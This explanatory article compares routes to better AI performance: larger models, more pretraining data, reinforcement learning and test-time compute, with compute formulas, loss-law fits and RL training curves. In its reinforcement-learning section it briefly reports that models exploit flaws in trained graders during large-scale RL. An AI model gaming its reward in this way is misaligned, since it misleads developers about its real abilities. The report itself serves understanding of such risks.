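# Test-time compute scaling versus parameter scaling as routes to better AI performance

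## What the three kinds of scaling are and how their costs are counted

Scaling means improving an AI model by using more computation. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes its reply one token at a time. A token is about the length of a short word. Developers can spend extra computation on a larger model, on more training, or on more work for each question after training. For years, nearly all the growth went into larger models and longer training. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how developers have since scaled up the computation behind each answer as well. All three kinds of scaling draw on the same chips and money, so to get the most from a budget, a developer has to know what each one costs and how much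 it improves the model's performance.

### Parameters, training and test-time compute

The size of a model is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A larger model has more room to store what it learns. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a small share of the parameters, called the active parameters. The computation needed to run such a model depends on the number of active parameters rather than on the total.

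Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that is typically trillions of tokens long, which produces a base model. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, the average error of those predictions on text the model has not seen; lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. More training can mean more tokens in pretraining or more steps of RL.

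Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation used to answer a question after training has finished. The methods discussed here leave the model's parameters unchanged. The most familiar form is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each additional token of reasoning requires another pass through the network. A system can also attempt the same question many times, revise its own drafts, or explore a branching tree of partial solutions. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as ways of using computation to improve accuracy.

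Making several attempts is of little use without a verifier to pick out a good one. A verifier is anything that checks or scores candidate answers, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a theorem, or a second model trained to grade. Some trained verifiers grade only the final answer, and others grade each step of the reasoning. Ji and colleagues note that step-by-step grading is more precise but takes more human effort to label the training examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that extra attempts help most with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, as many in mathematics and programming are. There is no easy, objective way to check open-ended writing or ambiguous advice.

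### Counting the operations

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. Two short formulas cover most of what follows. With N parameters and D training tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each generated token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard derivation of how many operations a model performs per token. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token for a model with N parameters. Generating text requires only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It calculates the effect of each parameter on the error and, separately,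 the effect of each intermediate value in the network. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as a forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per training token.

Researchers still use these rules. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds its budgets from both, and *UberWeb* (2026) applies the training formula to a range of recent open models, with N as the active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The calculation for RL has an extra term because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) counts a forward pass for generating the text, plus forward and backward passes for the update. When a model learns from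 its own attempts, the total is roughly 2N + 6N, or 8N, per token.

Apertus 70B, a fully open model from a group of Swiss institutions, has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, training it takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A more detailed count by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, came to 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher, so the formula is a good approximation.

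Such a model uses 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, FLOP to generate each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 45 billion such answers use as much compute as the training run. If the model reasons first and the whole reply runs to 20,000 tokens, each reply takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 2.25 billion replies equal the training run.

This comparison does not depend on the model's size, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D. Any model has used as much compute on inference as on pretraining once it has generated three tokens for every token it trained on, which here means 45 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text for a university but not for a large company. In October 2025 Google reported traffic of more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its AI products, a rate at which 45 trillion tokens take about a day. The Decoder fairly objected that this figure mostly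 reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real usage, but computing effort is what is being compared here.

The inference formula is least accurate for long replies because it leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones in its context. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) treats 2N as a limit that holds for large models or short contexts. Kaplan and colleagues give the extra term as 2 × layers × context length × width. For Apertus 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this term adds about 1% to the computation per token at a context of 1,000 tokens and about 19% at 20,000. Long reasoning therefore takes somewhat more computation than the formula predicts. The number of operations also doesn't translate directly into money or waiting time, which depend on memory and hardware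 as well.

### A fixed cost and a cost per question

A developer pays for training once, and every user shares the result. Test-time compute comes due again with each question. If a model answers Q questions over its lifetime with T tokens each, then

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NTQ

which is, in slightly different notation, the account that Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give of a model's lifetime costs. N appears in both terms. D appears only in the training term and T only in the inference term, and the comparison between the routes turns on this asymmetry.

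| Change | Cost of training | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Rises | Rises |
| More pretraining tokens | Rises | Stays the same |
| More RL | Rises | Same per token, but replies tend to lengthen |
| More test-time compute | Stays the same | Rises |

Two models in *UberWeb*'s list took nearly equal amounts of compute to train. Llama 3.2 1B has one billion parameters and trained on 9 trillion tokens, using 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. DatologyAI 8B has eight billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. But the larger model uses eight times as much compute for every token it generates.

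RL is a training cost that tends to add a test-time cost. In principle it changes only the values of the parameters and leaves the price of a token the same, but much of its benefit comes from teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that users also have to pay for more tokens to solve the harder tasks that RL makes possible.

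The number of questions a model will answer can decide which route takes less compute. If the 70-billion-parameter model answers only a million questions, at 1,000 tokens each, its training amounts to 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per answer, 45,000 times the compute needed to generate the answer. Even a thousandfold increase in test-time compute would add only about 2% to the lifetime total. At 45 billion questions, the same increase would take as much compute as a thousand training runs. Better training therefore suits a model that serves the public, while heavy test-time compute suits a small number of valuable problems. Training compute can't be reserved for hard questions, but a system can give them more test-time compute and easy ones less, a further advantage that Zhao stresses.

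Within limits, a developer can also trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. The exchange rate between them is the amount of inference compute that replaces a given amount of training compute at equal performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a simple example. A laboratory spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training compute lets it cut inference compute tenfold with no loss of quality, it then spends 10 units on each, and the total falls from 101 to 20. The example assumes an even exchange for simplicity, and the trade works only over a limited span, which Epoch AI says is often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that span, adding compute to one side saves less and less on the other.

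### What counts as a better return

"Better return" has three common meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about scaling. It can mean more performance for equal total compute, lower cost for equal performance, or the highest performance reachable at any cost. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a close counterpart of each in its review of ways to measure ability: the score at a fixed expenditure, the expenditure at a fixed score, and the score once more spending stops helping.

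The three comparisons can favor different models because performance curves cross and flatten. For example, a small model that makes many attempts at each question on a test might score 60% with 10 units of compute and 64% with 100, but never pass 65%. A large model might score 50% with 10 units, 64% with 30 and 80% with 100. On a budget of 10 units, the small model scores higher. The large model needs less than a third as much compute to reach 64%, and only the large model can reach 70%.

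The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,000 or so needed by models with ten times the training compute. Whether using less training compute is worthwhile depends on the number of questions, since the saving on training comes once and the extra tokens recur. At any given inference budget, the models with more training compute scored higher, so a comparison that ignored training compute would always favour them.

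The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that a score of about 27% took about 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year. A high cost per question when a model is released is therefore a poor guide to what the same performance will cost two years later.

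Researchers usually plot performance against the logarithm of compute, so that each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute, typically by ten. They do this partly because the budgets of interest run from thousands of tokens to hundreds of millions, and partly because returns diminish. Pretraining loss tends to fall by a constant fraction with each tenfold increase in resources, and many test-time results show a roughly constant gain in score with each tenfold increase in tokens. In a typical case from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. If that trend continued in a straight line on the logarithmic axis, the next gain of the same size would require a budget of 100 million tokens, which is 90 million more, compared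 with 9 million more for the first gain.

A straight line on such a chart means that compute has to grow exponentially for constant progress, as Forethought's essay discusses at length. It is easy to misread as steady progress from steady increases in compute. Because no score can pass 100%, the line bends into an S over a wide enough range. The charts show all three meanings of return in one picture. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in performance at equal compute. The horizontal gap is the difference in compute at equal performance, and because the axis is logarithmic, a shift to the left by a fixed distance means that compute falls by a fixed factor. The height at which a curve levels off is the best performance its method can reach. A single benchmark score gives only one point on one curve, so Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the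 ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, asked evaluators to report performance across a range of compute.

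## What a larger model and more training data buy

Until 2022, developers with more compute mostly spent it on larger models. The strongest argument for doing so came from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that the loss followed power laws. Every tenfold increase in any one of parameters, data or compute reduced the loss by a roughly constant percentage. From these curves they calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only about 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

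Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of training steps over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for all its runs. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked worse than they should have.

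DeepMind tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. It also needed a quarter as much compute as Gopher did to generate each token. Researchers have since called both the recipe and the formula behind it "Chinchilla".

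### The loss formula

Both teams were predicting the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the reported figure is the average over many tokens. The loss would be 0 for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 for one that always gave it a probability of one half.

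Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results to a formula with three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Some loss remains because many words could reasonably follow a phrase like "I really like", so no model can predict text perfectly. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens. The exponents a and b set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set how large they are to begin with.

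The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. They imply about 60 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, although the team's other methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

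These constants put the best ratio back at about 20. They also make it possible to compare the ways of spending ten times the compute. Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens:

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 10 times the parameters | 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
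| 10 times the tokens | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 0.160 | 0.066 | 2.044 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 |
| 100 times the compute, split evenly | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Using ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 0.088, and training on ten times as many tokens lowers it by almost the same amount, 0.087. Splitting the same increase in compute between parameters and tokens lowers it by 0.106, about a fifth more. Increasing only one of them eventually stops helping, because the part of the loss that depends on the other doesn't shrink. With 200 billion training tokens, even the largest model could not get below a loss of 1.970.

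Returns also diminish when model size and data grow together. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.106, and the next lowers it by 0.070. Each increase removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and E.

The formula also shows whether size or training data limits a model more. Apertus 70B trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, so its size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.032. Adding parameters would therefore lower its loss more than adding text. Developers accept this imbalance, called overtraining, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

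These figures are less exact than their decimals suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. A larger B with a larger exponent can fit the same runs nearly as well as a smaller B with a smaller exponent. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this kind of ambiguity. The usual fitting procedure searches from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best fit, but other fits that are nearly as good can give different predictions far outside the range of the data.

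The form of the equation is open to question too. In the Chinchilla formula, more data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's original. On one large set of training runs, the new law had about a third of Chinchilla's error when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting longer training. The two laws did about equally well on the most distant predictions. Chinchilla's main advice has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three inconsistent ways of counting the parameters in the original experiments and showed that the key results hold under all three.

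### When text runs short

Increasing parameters and training data together requires more and more text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (plausible range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). It projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. At Apertus's ratio, they would be enough for only 1.4 trillion parameters, so overtrained models reach the data limit at a much smaller size.

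One answer is to go through the same text more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four epochs lowered the loss almost as much as the same quantity of fresh text. After that the value of each pass faded. They described the decline with a formula for the amount of fresh data that the repeated data is worth:

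effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 epochs about 10.6 times, and 40 epochs about 15.2 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4 times. Near that limit, each extra pass takes as much compute as the first but adds almost nothing.

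That limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how best to train on a fixed body of text with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, larger models and more epochs eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised their training text. Much stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, fixed this. The best setting for weight decay, one form of regularisation, was 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss kept falling as the model grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. The researchers estimated that, with these methods combined, 200 million tokens could reach the same loss as about a billion under the standard recipe.

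Running an averaged group of models would take a lot of compute, so the team trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the group, to imitate it. The smaller model kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. Extra compute can therefore make up for some of the missing text, and much of that compute is used in training. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the team extrapolated from them to predict that the savings would persist with larger datasets.

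Developers can also choose better text, but strict filtering leaves less of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) point out that a large training run would have to repeat a heavily filtered corpus dozens of times, and that using a larger corpus of lower average quality works better. Laboratories also use models to write additional training text. Patel and Han leave open how far this synthetic data can extend the supply without making the model worse. If it can't do this, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall.

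### Adding parameters without equal compute

Text and compute per token both constrain a larger model. In the standard, or dense, design, compute per token rises with the number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without a proportional increase in compute per token. Most of its layers replace one large block of parameters with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model.

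DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, with N as the active parameters. Apertus 70B has about a tenth as many total parameters, but it took nearly twice as much compute to train and uses nearly twice as much for each token it generates.

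Hardware running DeepSeek-V3 still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, even though each token uses only some of them. Each expert also trains on only part of the text. The router picks eight of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, so an average expert learns from about 3% of the training tokens, or some 460 billion.

For such a model, the N in the loss formula has no single value. Using the 37 billion active parameters ignores most of what the model can store, while using all 671 billion assumes that every parameter works on every token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar and colleagues at Apple added a third variable to size and compute: sparsity, the share of parameters that stay inactive. They found that the best level of sparsity depends on which resource is limited. A developer comparing two models by size therefore needs at least the total and active parameter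 counts for each.

### How much of the progress comes from data

The loss formula describes a fixed training method, but methods and data improve every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the combined effect. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold.

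Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from the effect of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and a public collection of text from the same year. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. Comparing the models by loss would have been unfair because their training text varied, so they scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

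At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved performance as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would, and the newer model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were largely independent, and simply adding them accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The 2019 data collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train classifiers to pick out the text that improves a model most.

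The experiment's small scale limits how far its result generalizes. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and it is less than a six-hundred-thousandth of what Apertus 70B used. Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different split for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Many improvements in model design, such as mixture of experts, matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible or stable, and that benefit doesn't appear in a small run. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. That is well below the three estimates above, as one would expect if some of the gains appear only at scale.

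### Whether returns continue

For several years, outsiders had to guess whether the largest laboratories were still getting lower losses from pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as part of a proposal that developers agree on common limits. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 at its lowest point. The typical probability that the base model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. In December, Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, published Anthropic's curve, which also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

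The loss of OpenAI's models fell at a very uneven rate. In their METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, excluding a model that OpenAI labelled only as internal. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

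So OpenAI could still lower loss in 2026. It is much harder to tell how much compute this took, because the chart plots loss against time. Raschka reads the series as proof that pretraining has not levelled off, but would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without that plot, larger models, more or better data, and better algorithms are all possible causes of the improvement.

One explanation for the steep drop in loss after February requires no new discovery. A LessWrong commenter who writes as gw argued, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. On gw's reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used compute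 it had been holding for a run that worked. This fits the curve well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had barely a lower loss than GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and that only the larger GPT-4.5 stood out in between. If gw is right, the steep line after February is a poor guide to the future. A single line from the first point to the last falls by about 0.06 a year.

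The flat stretch is also weak evidence that pretraining had stopped improving, because a developer can use a more efficient method either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI may have chosen cheaper models in those years, and a chart of loss by date would not show such an improvement.

Some of the curve's shape might come from the measurement. OpenAI calculated the losses on text held out from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz reports that the company admits the sample is small. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the bend is real. He points out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens.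 Longer tokens are harder to guess, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) partly tests Ord's objection. Ivanov measured open models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three losses were closely correlated, and his results hardly changed with the choice among them. This makes it less likely that a test on code is badly misleading, but he could not run OpenAI's models, and their training data may contain a larger share of code than the open models' data does.

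OpenAI could settle most of this with data it presumably has. Losses per character on several kinds of text, with margins of error, would show whether the bend is real. The total parameters, active parameters and training tokens of each model would show how much of the bend is due to scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a way to measure algorithmic progress that OpenAI could use to isolate the effect of the algorithms. OpenAI would train a model with the new algorithms on the old compute budget, then find how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match it. Repeating that comparison with the old data and the new data would separate the remaining two causes.

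Even with all of these figures, the size of the achievement would depend on E, the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows for this text. The closer a model is to that limit, the more compute it takes to lower the loss by another hundredth. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the loss above E, as in the Chinchilla formula. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 13 times the compute if E is 0.5, and about 1,100 times if E is 0.7.

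### From loss to ability

Loss falls by less than a quarter of a point across OpenAI's whole series of models. Over the same span, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level work in cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The corrected Chinchilla formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses only 0.026 apart, but their MMLU scores differ by more than seven points.

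Small differences can matter a lot because errors compound. If a task takes 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the task 13% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 37% of the time, though its average loss per step is only 0.01 lower. On a single-step task, the same improvement would raise the score from 98% to 99%, which few users would notice.

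Where the loss falls also matters. An average fall of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, whether the model has become slightly better at predicting every token or much better at predicting ten of them, with the probability of the right token nearly tripling each time. With the same average loss, the model can now prove something it couldn't before if those ten are the decisive steps in a proof, but has about the same abilities if they are spelling conventions or variable names.

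Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict from scale than the loss is, a further complication that *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) analyses. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one, but the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure the probabilities of the wrong ones. A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35% while raising that of a wrong answer from 25% to 40%. Its loss on the right answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong.

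In principle, a model's loss can be a completely unreliable guide to its ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to some of the tokens in ordinary text, but it could still be extremely capable.

Models with similar pretraining loss can still differ in capability because of what happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, a difference that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits largely to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated the size of this effect across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He predicted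 each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the same period.

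## What more reinforcement learning buys

Reinforcement learning (RL) probably accounts for much of the yearly gain that Ivanov found at equal pretraining loss. Laboratories began scaling up RL for reasoning only around 2024, so researchers know less about its returns than about pretraining's. Some of the evidence comes from company charts with no numbers on the compute axis.

### One training step

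*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an RL run in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it any worked solutions, and named the result R1-Zero.

In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. An attempt consisted of a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program then checked the answers, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The training algorithm compared each score with the others for the same problem:

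advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits the size of the change so that one batch can't move the model too far. All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so a false start in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive step.

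If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. RL therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and developers have to find harder ones as the model improves.

DeepSeek checked the answers with fixed rules because it had found that a model learns to exploit a trained verifier's flaws during large-scale RL. It did use trained graders to reward general helpfulness in R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, but only in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. The risk that models will exploit trained graders is one reason RL has concentrated on tasks with answers that a program can check.

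### What a step costs and how much it teaches

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Most of the hardware's time in such a run goes into generating attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 80 GPUs (the processors that run these models), 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the parameters.

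Generation takes only 2N of the 8N operations per token, or a quarter. If both groups of GPUs stayed busy, each GPU generating attempts performed roughly a twelfth as many operations per hour as each GPU updating the model. A model has to write its tokens one after another, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle, while the update can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together.

The size of an RL run relative to pretraining depends heavily on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If its attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the 8N rule gives 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.5% of the FLOP used in pretraining.

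Reinforcement learning gives the model very little information for the computation it uses. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. In pretraining, the model gets the right answer at every token, and at a loss of 2.1 each token provides about three bits that the model failed to predict. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimates that pretraining yields more than 10,000 times as much information per FLOP.

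But a bit from an RL score can be more useful than a bit from ordinary text, because the score measures whether the model can solve a problem, and much of what a model learns from text has no bearing on that. R1-Zero's 5.3 million scores held at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, and training on them greatly improved its mathematical performance.

### How performance grows

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published in September 2024, included the first public curve showing how a large reasoning model improved with more RL. It plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against the logarithm of training compute, and the points lay close to a straight line. By Ord's reading, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% as compute grew a hundredfold.

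During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies grew throughout training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had instructed the model to write more. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the cap on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

Khatri and colleagues made the first large study of how such curves continue, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They trained models on mathematics problems, measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

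pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In their longest run, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave an A of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and an M of about 10,900 GPU-hours. By this formula, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added about 5% of the possible gain, and a run ten times as long could add only the last 2%. The researchers had correctly predicted the second half of the curve from the first.

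The ceiling belongs to one combination of model, data and method, and the team raised it in several ways:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same model, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same model, batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 4,242 |

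Repeated runs of the standard recipe gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so all three improvements are probably real. Longer attempts and larger batches each took more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. The larger model had the highest ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Some improvements needed no extra compute. In an earlier version of the recipe, for example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

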